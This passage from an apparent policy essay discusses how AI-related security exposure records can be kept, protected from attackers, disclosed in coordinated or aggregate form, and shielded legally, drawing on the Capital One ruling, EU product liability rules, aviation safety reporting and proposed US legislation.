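McGregor suggests that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that engineers learn from them without adding to the company's liability. But in the United States, legal privilege protects a lawyer's advice, not the underlying facts. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had directed the work, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. A register that engineers use every day would be even harder to present as legal advice. American federal courts also generally don't let a victim use repairs made after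 an accident as proof of negligence, but that rule doesn't protect a list of dangers written before the accident.

In Europe, lawyers have traditionally had less access to the other side's documents. New EU product liability rules cover software and allow courts to order the disclosure of evidence. If a manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that its product was defective. Member states are due to apply the rules to products sold after 9 December 2026.

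### Keeping the records from attackers

An open exposure record often describes an unfixed danger in a named organisation's systems, whereas a published software flaw usually comes with a fix. A central collection of these records would be an obvious target, even if a government held it. In January 2024, an intruder got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but it still had to warn the plants.

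A regulator can reduce this danger by holding summaries instead of full records. It can find overdue repairs and common suppliers without knowing the name of an account or the location of a stray token. The deployer can keep those details and show them to an inspector. Because the regulator would rely on the deployer to report severity honestly, the inspector would have to compare a sample of the summaries with the full records.

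Security researchers already use coordinated disclosure for flaws in products. The finder privately reports the flaw to whoever can fix it, and they agree on a deadline, often 90 days away. The details become public when a fix is available or the deadline passes. The deadline keeps a supplier from ignoring the report indefinitely, and the delay gives users some protection.

This works less well for combinations of products. An email assistant might use one company's model, another's mail service and a third's file search, and each supplier could reasonably reply that it had no defect to fix. A coordinator would have to find the supplier that could most easily block the route and persuade it to act for the benefit of the others' customers. That supplier might be the mail service, which could offer a read-only permission.

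If a combination exists in only one company, outsiders have nothing to repair. The company can fix it privately and then publish the pattern, such as "a token for managing web domains could also delete databases", without naming itself or giving details of its network. Other companies would learn what to look for without attackers learning much about any particular target.

Aggregate figures are safer still if the groups are large enough. If a regulator announces that 300 of the 4,000 agents at a country's banks can reach live systems from a test environment, an attacker gains almost nothing. But if it announces that one of the country's three payment processors has such an agent, the attacker has only three places to try. To reduce this risk, the regulator could combine small groups and publish the figures several months late. The drawback of aggregate figures is that customers would not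 learn which organisation had left them at risk.

### Protection for people and companies that report

Aviation has a well-tested way to encourage reports. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

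The system protects individuals, who are often the first to notice a problem. A developer may fear being blamed for admitting that they switched off an agent's approvals, and an administrator may fear the same for reporting a colleague's credentials. The Defense Department proposal would create a similar protected channel for military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, warns that this protection may be weaker than it looks because it bars retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", so a contractor could still be penalised if the department gave another reason. Wiley also expects that broad reporting duties could make contractors more reluctant to share unfinished models with the government.

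Moran's bill would protect companies instead. A victim could not use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and the government could not use the information to regulate or penalise the developer. Officials could still act to prevent a danger, and the developer would still be liable for the underlying conduct if a victim could prove the case from other sources. The protection also covers material created for "the sole purpose" of making a report. An internal register that staff use to assign and test repairs has other purposes, so a victim's lawyers could probably still obtain it. The bill would therefore do little about the fear that stops companies from keeping records for their own staff.

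Congress could extend the protection to internal registers, but a company could then list a serious danger, leave it in place for years and keep the proof from the people it harmed. A narrower rule would protect the record only while the company met its repair deadlines, or had accepted the risk for a limited time with stated reasons. Companies would then have a legal reason both to record exposures and to fix them on time. Courts would have to judge whether the deadlines and reasons were genuine, since a company could otherwise keep its protection by giving itself ten years for every repair.
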